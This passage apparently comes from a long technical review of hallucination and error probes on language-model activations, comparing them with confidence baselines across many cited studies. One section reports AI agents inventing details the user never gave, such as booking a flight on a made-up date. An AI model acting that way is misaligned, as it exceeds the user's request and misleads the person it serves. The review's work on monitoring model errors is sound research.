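A simpler probe uses only the average activations of wrong and right answers:

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \delta \cdot h.$$

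Suppose the activations have two entries, with an average of (0, 0) for right answers and (2, 1) for wrong ones. The score is then $2h_1 + h_2$. The point halfway between the averages scores 2.5, which can serve as the threshold. The probe then flags a wrong answer at (1, 1), which scores 3, but it also flags a right answer at (3, 0), which scores 6.

The false alarm happens because the score ignores how much each entry normally varies. Suppose that within each group, the first entry has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has one of 0.5. Wrong answers then differ from right ones by one standard deviation in the first entry and two in the second. The second entry is the better clue, but the score gives it half as much weight. Dividing each part of $\delta$ by the variance of its entry corrects this:

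$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(\tfrac{2}{4}, \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) = (0.5,\ 4).$$

The halfway point still scores 2.5, but the wrong answer now scores 4.5 and the right one 1.5. If both groups follow normal distributions, this correction raises the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.94. A logistic regression with enough data would find the same direction by itself.

### Why simple probes do as well as complex ones

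Real activations behave much like this example in the experiments of *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. It compared probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that supply both right and wrong answers. These are the average AUROCs:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 0.834 |
| The same, corrected for variances and correlations | 0.920 |
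| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |

The difference between the averages provides most of the signal, and correcting for variances and correlations provides most of the rest. Like the Mahalanobis distance, that correction needs a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate, but a penalty on the weights deals with this problem well. The neural network could have used more complicated differences between right and wrong answers, but it never beat logistic regression by more than 0.001. None of the eleven more elaborate designs, such as probes that track changes between layers, scored above 0.890.

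The activations for right and wrong answers form two groups that have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in where they are centred. The best boundary between two such groups is flat, and a logistic regression can already draw one. Extra flexibility mostly gives a probe more ways to fit noise.

The paper also reports that removing the direction $\delta$ from the activations lowers detection to chance. But removing $\delta$ gives the two groups the same average, and a logistic regression fitted to such groups gives every entry a weight of zero, whatever other differences exist. The drop to chance is therefore weaker evidence that the signal is simple than the neural network's failure to gain anything.

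A more serious limitation is that the models did not write the answers in these datasets. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction $\delta$ computed from the supplied TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself. A model's own mistakes are falsehoods to which it assigned enough probability to write them, so they may resemble truths in its internal signals more than falsehoods from elsewhere do. The paper also cites other research in which neural networks outperformed linear probes on freely written text. A simple probe is therefore a sensible first choice, but the evidence that no more complex method can beat it comes from classifying supplied answers rather than detecting a model's own errors.

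### Which layer and token to read

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained SAPLMA, an influential early probe that also appeared in *PARALLAX*. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they made false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of the same table, such as giving hydrogen's atomic number as 34 instead of 1. They ran each sentence through a language model and trained a small neural network to predict from the model's activations whether the sentence was true, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing.

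The classifier's average accuracy was 71% with the language model OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA2-7b, where guessing would give 50%. Azaria and Mitchell trained the same classifier on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, and it reached only 54%, so the wording of the sentences doesn't explain the result. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, after showing it a few solved examples, also gave 54%.

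The choice of layer mattered for OPT-6.7b, where the 20th of 32 layers did best, at 71%, and the last layer reached 64%. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the last layer mostly chooses the next token, while early layers process simpler properties of the text. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports that the best layer differed between models but its neighbours did almost as well. Always using the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer, so an operator with few labels loses little by not searching for the best one.

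The choice of token can matter more. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models write answers of any length to questions from ten datasets. If a model writes a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, its correctness depends on the word "Hartford". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response or of the question. Orgad and colleagues instead used a language model to find the exact answer, meaning the words that would make the response right or wrong if someone changed them, and read the activations at its last token. These are AUROCs on trivia, on sentences where a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and on mathematics:

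| Detector | Mistral 7B: trivia | Winobias | Maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, end of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
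| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Reading the exact answer helped the probe in every column, but the gain on trivia was 0.14 with Mistral and 0.02 with Llama. It also helped the confidence score on trivia and mathematics. A study that gives the probe the exact answer but averages confidence over the whole response would therefore exaggerate the probe's advantage.

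Orgad and colleagues found that these signals were specific to the skill a task requires, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. They argue that models have several such signals rather than a single one for truth.

### Whether the model has the right answer inside

A probe might work because the model has computed the correct answer but writes a different one. To test this, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select the one most likely to be right. Accuracy improved on all three tasks. It rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of trivia questions, including questions on which the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently write an incorrect one.

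The largest gains partly reflect how Orgad and colleagues formed the groups. In the example just given, one wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples, so choosing the most common answer nearly always fails and even a random choice would do better. The improvement across all questions is more convincing. The 30 answers are to the same question, so the probe can't choose among them by recognising that the question is hard, and must be using something about the answers themselves.

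Arithmetic allows a more direct test because a researcher can look for the correct number in the activations. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. They trained one probe to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum. Together, the probes form a detector that flags an error when their predictions differ.

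In the later layers, the digits lay roughly in a circle, like the hours on a clock. One type of probe therefore reads an angle and converts it to a digit:

$$\theta = \text{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\ w_2 \cdot h), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}.$$

The two weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ turn the activations into a point on a plane, and $\theta$ is the direction of that point from the centre. For example, an angle of 108 degrees means the digit 3. This probe did about as well as a neural network, while a linear regression, which places the digits along a line, did poorly.

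Sun and colleagues used 800 sums, half of which the model had got wrong, and held out 30% for testing. In the last layers, the best probes predicted both the model's digit and the correct digit with over 90% accuracy. Most of the error detectors also exceeded 90%, and some came close to 95%.

The second probe might have learned to add instead of finding an answer the model had already computed. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of the two numbers being added. These probes were 88% to 100% accurate at the fifth layer, so a probe that could add by itself should have been able to predict the correct sum there. But probes predicted the sum well only in much deeper layers.

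This doesn't mean the complete correct answer is present. The first digit of 327 + 471 depends only on 3 + 4 and on whether the tens carry over, so a rough estimate of the total is usually enough to predict it. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result. A few hundred training sums are too few to teach a small network addition from scratch, but they might be enough to teach it to finish a calculation the model has nearly completed.

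The same detectors were still about 85% accurate on the addition steps of school word problems. In a follow-up, the best of them flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. When Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the flagged steps, it corrected at most 12% of the wrong ones, so simply asking again rarely produced the correct answer, even if the model encoded it internally.

### Which errors a probe misses

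Subhnil and Belkhiter ran a much larger test on hard mathematics, with 35,854 problems and 144,000 solutions from each of two Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model got about 20% of its solutions wrong, and the 8-billion-parameter model got 17% wrong. The study's main probe is a small transformer that reads activations from two upper-middle layers at each step of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be right.

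The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A text classifier reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger one using only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or revised its work, where the final answer appeared, and how many sentences there were. Before the test, Subhnil and Belkhiter had decided that a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe uses information in the activations, and the probe's lead was smaller than that. Combining both detectors raised the text classifier's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04, so the activations seem to add something. But the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72 when they removed the part of its score predictable from the solution's length, the problem's difficulty and source, and the form of the answer.

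They also wanted to know which wrong solutions the probe misses. For each wrong solution, they restarted the model from many points along the way, usually eight times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. Let $V_t$ be this success rate after step $t$, with step 0 being the problem alone. The best success rate from step $t$ onwards is

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}.$$

The fatal step is the first step $t$ at which the success rate $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. If the success rates at steps 0 to 4 are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0 and 0, the fatal step is step 3, because the rate falls from 0.5 to 0 there. If $V^*_0$ is 0.1 or less, the problem is too hard for the model. If the success rate is still above 0.1 at the last tested point, the solution is a near miss, and another attempt from that point could have worked.

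| Type of wrong solution | Share, 8B model | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Fatal step | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

Here the probe misses a wrong solution if it gives that solution at least a 50% chance of being right. These miss rates are high partly because of that threshold. Most solutions are right, so a well-calibrated probe seldom gives any of them less than a 50% chance.

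Changing the threshold would not remove the difference between the types. On the larger model, the probe rated a random fatal-step solution as more likely to be right than a random near miss 76% of the time. The difference in miss rates remained when Subhnil and Belkhiter accounted for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the success rate at the start, although on the smaller model it shrank to about 4 percentage points. A possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that near misses still contain signs of hesitation, while after a fatal step a model often continues confidently to a wrong answer.

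Subhnil and Belkhiter trained a different probe on the same activations, but for wrong solutions they used the success rates from the restarts as targets. This probe reversed the order, and on the larger model it rated a random fatal-step solution above a random near miss only 40% of the time. Near misses have a higher success rate at the end by definition, so a probe trained on these rates learns to score them higher. The two probes also differ in other details of their training, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. An operator who cares about one type of error can't assume that a probe trained on final answers will give that type priority.

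A probe that could identify the fatal step would save a reviewer from reading the whole solution. Subhnil and Belkhiter compared several such probes with a rule that always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through. With a fraction of 0.75, the rule picks step 15 if the last step is step 20. On the smaller model, the rule was within two steps of the fatal one in 46.9% of cases, while a probe trained for this task averaged 46.3% under the better of two training settings. None of its ten training runs beat the rule, but averaging five of these probes under that setting beat it by 2.6 percentage points. On the larger model, the only probe they tested reached 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

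These results may underestimate what the activations contain. In about half of the solutions, an indexing error made the probe read activations from an earlier step instead of the final one. Eight restarts per point also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, so some of the fatal steps used as labels are probably wrong. Subhnil and Belkhiter think this second problem matters more. Restarting the model can also locate fatal steps without a probe, but only on problems where someone knows the correct answer and can count the successes.

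### What a probe detects

A high error score could mean that the model has partly computed a better answer, that it is uncertain, or just that it often fails on similar questions. An overseer would respond differently in each case. For example, they might be able to recover a better answer from inside the model, but they would need another source of information for a question the model usually fails.

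Running a probe before the model answers shows how much the probe can learn from the question alone. In tests by Orgad and colleagues, probes at the end of the question already had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 after the first reasoning step, before any error appears in the text, and a best result of 0.95. A probe can't detect a mistake the model hasn't made yet, so the early signal must come from something like the question's difficulty, or from the model starting on an approach that usually fails.

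Such early predictions can also have high accuracy while being only slightly better than guessing. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy from activations at the first output token. On trivia questions, always guessing the more common outcome, correct or incorrect, would have been right 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 70% with this guess, 76% with their classifier on hidden states, and 79% when the model was asked how confident it was.

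The experiment with 30 sampled answers is valuable because comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. It doesn't remove the effect of uncertainty, since the model's confidence may also have varied between answers.

Other results suggest that much of what probes detect is uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict how a model would behave if asked the same trivia question 30 times. The probes identified questions that would draw more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but managed only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A probe that detects recall would probably miss the error of the model that always names aluminium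 as the lightest structural metal, because the model is recalling that answer.

But probes seem to measure more than uncertainty. Tan and colleagues' probe still detected self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy missed. However, the right and wrong answers in that test came from different questions, so differences in question difficulty could explain part of the probe's success.

Changing the activations can test whether the signal influences the answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tried four such interventions, and none corrected the errors. One replaced the activations in wrong solutions with those from correct ones, and accuracy fell to 0% because the output became incoherent. The paper concludes that the signal indicates errors but doesn't cause them. The incoherent output makes that intervention weak evidence for this conclusion, but Subhnil and Belkhiter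 note that a gentler one, pushing the activations along the probe's direction, didn't consistently improve accuracy either.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found the opposite on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Removing the direction $\delta$ made Qwen2.5-7B more truthful, and strengthening it made the model less truthful. The model was choosing among supplied answers, which may depend on different signals than writing its own. The disagreement matters mainly to operators who want to correct errors by editing activations, because that requires a signal that influences the answer.

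A more decisive experiment would pair a right and a wrong answer that the same model gave to the same question with equal probability. A probe that identified the wrong answer in these pairs could not be relying on the question's difficulty or the model's confidence. None of these studies reports that comparison.

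## How much internal signals add to confidence

Most of the probes described so far beat the model's raw confidence, but the comparison favoured them because they were trained on labelled answers, while the confidence score was usually a single probability with no fitting. When Subhnil and Belkhiter trained a classifier on the same labels using only features of the text, it nearly matched their probe. In *PARALLAX*, a control that compared wording beat many detectors that used activations. A probe's lead over raw confidence therefore reflects both the activations and the labels.

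### A fair comparison

Training on labels can greatly improve on raw confidence, even without internal signals. The classifiers in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) use only a model's output logits, not its activations. Under the same limit on lost correct answers, one of them had a correct-abstention rate of 74%, compared with 59% for the maximum softmax probability. A probe on activations could therefore outperform raw confidence by a similar margin without using any information that the outputs lack.

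A fair comparison has four steps:

1. Collect and label answers from one model, and split them by question, so that no question contributes answers to both the training and the test data.
2. Train a baseline classifier on what an overseer can read without internal access, such as several confidence scores, the answer's length and facts about the question.
3. Train another classifier on the same answers, with the same inputs plus the activations.
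4. Score both classifiers on the same test answers and compute

$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline inputs} + \text{activations}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline inputs}).$$

The baseline needs more than one confidence score, because fitting a single score to labels usually doesn't change how it ranks outputs. For long reasoning, the baseline can also include features that describe how the model's uncertainty changes along the way. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* reports AUROCs of up to 0.807 from a few such features, including the uncertainty's slope. Stated confidence is a poor baseline by itself. For the models and task in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), it worked almost like a yes-or-no check of whether the output looked plausible.

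Comparing the probe's AUROC with the baseline's doesn't show how much the probe adds. Suppose each score follows a normal distribution with the same spread among right and wrong answers. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances between the two averages, in standard deviations, for confidence and for the probe, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two scores within each group. The best weighted sum of the scores then separates the groups by

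$$d = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2r\,d_1 d_2}{1-r^2}}.$$

With $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0.8$, confidence has an AUROC of 0.76 and the probe has an AUROC of 0.71. Combining them gives 0.82 if the scores are uncorrelated, but only 0.76 if their correlation is 0.8, in which case the probe adds nothing.

The uncorrelated case also occurs in practice. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a hidden-state probe on a Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.877 over all questions, and the entropy of the first answer token had an AUROC of 0.879. Combining the two gave an AUROC 0.07 higher than entropy alone. On a Llama and a Gemma model, the probe alone outperformed entropy by 0.15 and 0.11, respectively.

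### Large gains where confidence ranks errors badly

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, report some of the largest gains. They measure how a prediction develops from layer to layer. Each layer's MLP adds a vector $m_\ell$ to the hidden state, and $s_\ell$ is the sum of these vectors up to layer $\ell$. One of their eleven features is coherence, which compares the length of the sum with the total length of the steps:

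$$\text{coherence}_\ell = \frac{\|s_\ell\|}{\sum_{k \le \ell}\|m_k\|}.$$

Two steps of length 1 have a coherence of 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Other features measure how sharply the path turns and whether a layer's step points away from where the path ends. A logistic regression takes these features for every layer, plus each feature multiplied by the model's confidence, so a sharp turn can count for more when confidence is high.

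Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of 10,000 four-option questions. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve (the average error rate among accepted answers) in percent, averaged over the models. It also shows the range of reductions for individual models.

| Questions | Confidence alone | Probe with confidence | Reduction for single models |
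|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Everyday inference | 13.0 | 10.9 | 0.3 to 5.3 |
| General knowledge | 21.1 | 16.5 | −0.2 to 21.8 |
| Choosing a reply in a dialogue | 23.3 | 17.1 | 3.9 to 11.5 |
| Choosing a summary | 34.2 | 17.4 | 9.7 to 21.1 |

The probe did better in 41 of the 45 combinations and only slightly worse in the other four. The gains were largest where confidence worked worst. With the smallest Llama model on general knowledge, the area fell from 50.5 to 28.7. Ranking answers at random gives an area equal to the model's error rate, so this model's confidence ranked its answers worse than chance unless it got more than half of the questions wrong.

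This comparison lacks a fitted confidence baseline. For each question set, the probe learned from 8,000 labelled answers, while the confidence score was the raw top probability. A classifier trained on all four option probabilities might have learned, for example, that one model's confident choices of option A are often wrong. Eusebi and colleagues report that right and wrong answers with the same top probability take different paths through the layers. The activations therefore contain information that the top probability lacks, but the other three probabilities might contain some of it.

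*Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports that a probe outperformed the model's own confidence on school mathematics problems with noisy prompts. The model was a diffusion language model, which writes by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. The researchers fitted the probe on 200 labelled prompts, froze it, and used it to choose which half of 400 new prompts to answer. Of the 200 answers accepted, 101 were right, compared with 85 when the model's confidence was used and about 74 for a random half. A perfect ranking would have included about 149 right answers. The probe achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over a random half, and confidence about a seventh.

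### Errors that only the probe catches

A probe that ranks errors worse than confidence does can still be useful if it catches different ones. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes for this purpose on Wikipedia text. The loss $\ell_i$ at token $i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next token. Carmichael estimated the loss from the model's top probability $p_i$ and the length of the activation vector $h_i$, then marked the tokens where the real loss was higher than the estimate:

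$$y_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \ell_i > a + b\,p_i + c\,\|h_i\|, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

A linear probe then learned to predict $y_i$ from the activations. This target trains the probe to find information that the top probability leaves out. It also requires no correctness labels, because any text already contains the next words.

Much of such a probe's signal still overlaps with confidence. Across 14 models, controlling for the top probability and the activation length removed an average of 60% of the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.24, and to 0.10 when Carmichael also controlled for the entropy.

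The remaining signal varied a lot between models. It was 0.31 in Mistral 7B and 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same number of layers and attention heads and equally long activation vectors. In a Pythia model, it fell from 0.31 early in training to 0.11 at the end, although the model became much better at predicting text. An operator who replaces a model, even with a later version of the same one, therefore has to measure the signal again.

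Carmichael then applied the Wikipedia probes to three question sets with three models. Confidence and the probe each flagged the 20% of answers they rated most suspicious. In seven of the nine combinations, the probe alone caught between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. (The paper's abstract describes this as one in eight of the errors that confidence misses, but the percentages are shares of all errors.)

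Random flagging would also catch some errors that confidence misses. If confidence catches a share $c$ of the errors and a random monitor flags a share $f$ of the answers, the random monitor alone catches

$$f\,(1-c)$$

of all errors. With $f$ at 20% and $c$ at 50%, that is 10%. Carmichael calculated a chance rate of this kind for GPT-2 on ordinary text. It was 13.0%, and the probe caught 14.9%. There is no such calculation for the question sets, and Carmichael does not claim that the probes beat chance there.

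The best result on those sets was 13.4%, from a Qwen model that got 40% of its medical exam questions wrong. Confidence flagged only half as many answers as were wrong, so it could catch at most half of the errors, which puts the chance rate at 10% or higher. If confidence had flagged answers at random, the chance rate would have been 16%. The probe beat chance only if confidence caught more than a third of the errors, which requires about two thirds of the answers it flagged to be wrong. That is plausible, but the probe's advantage would then be at most 3.4 percentage points.

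A reviewer with time to check more answers could check those with the next-lowest confidence instead of those the probe flags. Carmichael found that confidence flags were right more often than the probe's at every flag rate tested. The number of errors caught only by the probe doesn't show which use of the extra time would find more errors. The probes had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 on fluent falsehoods that the models stated with high confidence, which are the errors that confidence is least able to catch.

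### Question difficulty as a rival explanation

A detector can get a high AUROC by recognising hard questions, without using any information about the particular answer. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 45% of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. A detector that flags every answer to a hard question has an AUROC of 0.80. But it gives all answers to the same question the same score, so it can't distinguish a right answer to that question from a wrong one.

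Knowing which questions are hard helps a doctor decide which files to send to a specialist. But the length of the file or the type of disease might also show which questions are hard, without access to the model's internals. And if all the questions are hard, as they may be when nobody can grade the answers, a difficulty detector gives them all similar scores.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this explanation on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. In each logic puzzle, the model had to decide from a list of facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin excluded solutions in which a program detected an answer within those tokens.

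On the first set of puzzles, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But prompt length and the number of rules needed for the proof reached 0.686 by themselves. Because Kirin checked this only after seeing the result, a second test used 1,164 harder puzzles and an analysis fixed in advance. Its baseline included six facts about each question.

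| Inputs | AUROC on the second set |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question facts | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The activations seem to add 0.153 over token confidence alone. They add 0.053 over the fuller baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The fuller baseline is slightly too strong because one of its six facts is the correct option, which an operator wouldn't know.

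Kirin also found that earlier versions of the study had combined the inputs incorrectly. They had compressed 24,576 activation values together with a handful of surface features, which left the surface features with almost no weight. The combined classifier then scored the same as one using only the activations, so comparing them didn't measure what either kind of input added to the other.

Comparing two answers to the same question keeps difficulty constant. In 73 such pairs from the second set, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%). Token confidence and the question facts did so 52% of the time. The probe was therefore detecting something besides difficulty.

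Whatever the probe detected was also visible in the text. A simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. Timing may explain much of the signal. Kirin scored all 237 pairs in the second set and found that the wrong solution reached its answer first in 78% of them. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. The probe picked the right answer 53% of the time on school mathematics and 57% of the time on a closely related model, and both results are compatible with chance.

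Studies of other models also suggest that question difficulty accounts for much of what probes detect. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), probes on a Qwen and a Ministral model had AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.64 when separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question, 0.07 to 0.24 below their overall AUROCs. Counting how often each answer appeared among the samples worked just as well. Picking the sample with the highest probe score was about as accurate as picking the most common answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues got a more encouraging result from 30 samples. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes on a forecasting model reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning.

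### Comparisons that end nearly level

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha et al., 2026) also kept difficulty constant by comparing several programs that a model wrote for the same task. A program counted as correct if it passed automatic tests. On DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that writes code, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for the model's token entropy. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the program's log-probability.

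The DiffuCoder figures come from only 19 programming tasks, so they can't establish a small difference in either direction. The comparison also favoured the probe, because the probe was trained on labels and the confidence scores weren't, and because Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they report. The probes did detect more than coding style, since they still had AUROCs of about 0.67 to 0.69 when passing and failing programs differed by a small edit, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". But the side-by-side comparison doesn't show whether adding a probe to a confidence score would improve it.

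Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, came closer to the fair comparison, but they predicted something other than errors. They wrote groups of four physics problems that differ only in one irrelevant detail. In one group, the problem is to find the kinetic energy of an object, and the irrelevant detail is the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the smallest floor and the largest. They counted a group as sensitive if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5 nats from the first version to any other.

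The probe used the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether a group was sensitive. Mishra and colleagues compared it on the same groups with eight predictors that use no activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier trained on the model's token entropy with the same labels and 0.651 for a classifier that used the words of the prompt.

Mishra and colleagues compared the probe with the entropy classifier using a paired bootstrap. They drew groups at random with replacement, computed both AUROCs on the same draw, and recorded the difference, repeating this 10,000 times. They conclude that the two predictors perform on par. With only 135 groups, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, so the probe's lead of 0.033 is weak evidence that it is better. If they had compared the probe only with the wording of the prompts, its lead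 would have been 0.109.

### Errors that a reader of the text can find

Even a clear lead over confidence doesn't prove that an overseer needs the activations. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied agents that fill in details the user never gave. A user might ask for a flight from Melbourne to Sydney, and the agent books one for a date it made up. Agents often do this with high confidence. These are the AUROCs for an agent built on Qwen3-4B:

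| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 |
| Token entropy | 0.674 |
| Linear probe | 0.782 |
| Separate model trained to judge the text | 0.915 |
| Adapter trained on the agent's own model | 0.966 |

The probe beat token entropy by 0.108. The separate model was trained on the same data as the probe but did far better by reading the conversation and checking whether the user had mentioned a date. On tools from a different collection, the separate model's AUROC was still 0.884, while the probe's fell to 0.616.

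Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's adapter is a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the agent's model. After the agent writes a tool call, the adapter identifies any invented detail before the call takes effect. With a threshold that flags 1% of sound calls, it caught 39% of the invented details, compared with 28% for the text judge and 4% for the probe.

It's hard to tell how much of the adapter's lead comes from internal access. The adapter changes the activations as it reads the conversation, so it works partly like another model trained to read the text. The text judge also used a different underlying model, and the adapter's lead was smaller on a second agent (0.926 versus 0.903). The test sets differ too, since those for the entropy scores and the probe didn't include calls to the wrong tool. The adapter's practical advantage is speed, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a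 separate model to read the whole conversation.

### When internal access has been worth it

The case for reading activations is strongest when an operator has only one answer to judge, labels from similar questions, and reason to distrust the model's probabilities. Kirin tested the single-answer case on 614 logic answers, using activations from the written reasoning up to the line that gives the final answer. If the operator accepts the 70% of answers that look safest, accuracy among them is 92.6% with the activations and 88.4% with only the answer's length and confidence. That is roughly 32 errors instead of 50 among about 430 accepted answers.

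A probe needs very little computation compared with repeated sampling. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token it generates, so generating ten extra answers of 500 tokens takes about 80 trillion operations. A linear probe on 4,096 activations takes about 8,000. Labeling the data to train the probe is a larger expense than running it. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most leading AI companies don't have.

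The probe may add little when an operator can sample several answers to each question. Kirin built a baseline from four finished answers per question, using their length, their confidence, how many agreed, and facts about the question. Adding the probe on the first 48 tokens changed the average error rate among accepted answers by less than 0.1 percentage points on the logic puzzles, and a similar probe did no better on school mathematics. The logic probe did contain some information that agreement lacks. Among puzzle answers that every other readable sample agreed with, it ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so few of the answers it flagged would be real errors.

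A probe could also reduce the computation needed for sampling by stopping bad attempts early. In another of Kirin's tests, the model started six solutions to each puzzle and continued only the two that the probe scored highest after 80 tokens. This gave a right answer on 45.6% of puzzles, compared with 40.6% when the model finished three solutions and the same probe chose among them. The interval for the difference, −2.2 to 12.2 points, includes zero. Early stopping also used slightly more tokens per puzzle (868 instead of 814), so it didn't save computation.

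Better error scores are useful only if they lead to better decisions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 3,957 tasks, such as recognising deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. The AI model was right on 65.3% of the tasks and groups of three people on 62.5%, but they often made different mistakes. Accuracy would have been 78.0% if the right answer had been chosen whenever either the model or the group had it.

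Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of using confidence scores, without activations, to choose between the human and the AI answer. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The AI models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68. Better-calibrated scores did not necessarily identify more errors. Raising those AUROCs by 0.05, about what activations added to Kirin's full baseline, would probably recover only a small part of the 12.7 points available.

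## Training on questions people can grade and testing on others

A hospital might have thousands of old files in which a biopsy or the later course of the illness confirmed the diagnosis. It could grade a model's answers against those diagnoses, train a probe on the graded answers, and then run the probe on files whose diagnosis no specialist can settle. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization when the new questions are harder than the old ones.

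The strategy works only if the same internal pattern accompanies errors in both places. Let $\delta_{\text{old}}$ be the average activation of wrong answers minus that of right answers on the old files, and $\delta_{\text{new}}$ the same difference on the new ones. Suppose activations vary equally in every direction, both differences are $d$ standard deviations long, and the angle between them is $\theta$. A probe that scores the new answers along $\delta_{\text{old}}$ then has an AUROC of

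$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. With $d = 2$, the AUROC is 0.92 if the two directions are the same, 0.76 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0.50 if they are perpendicular. At 120 degrees it is 0.24, so the probe rates right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. A probe trained on the new files would reach 0.92 in all four cases, but it would need their labels.

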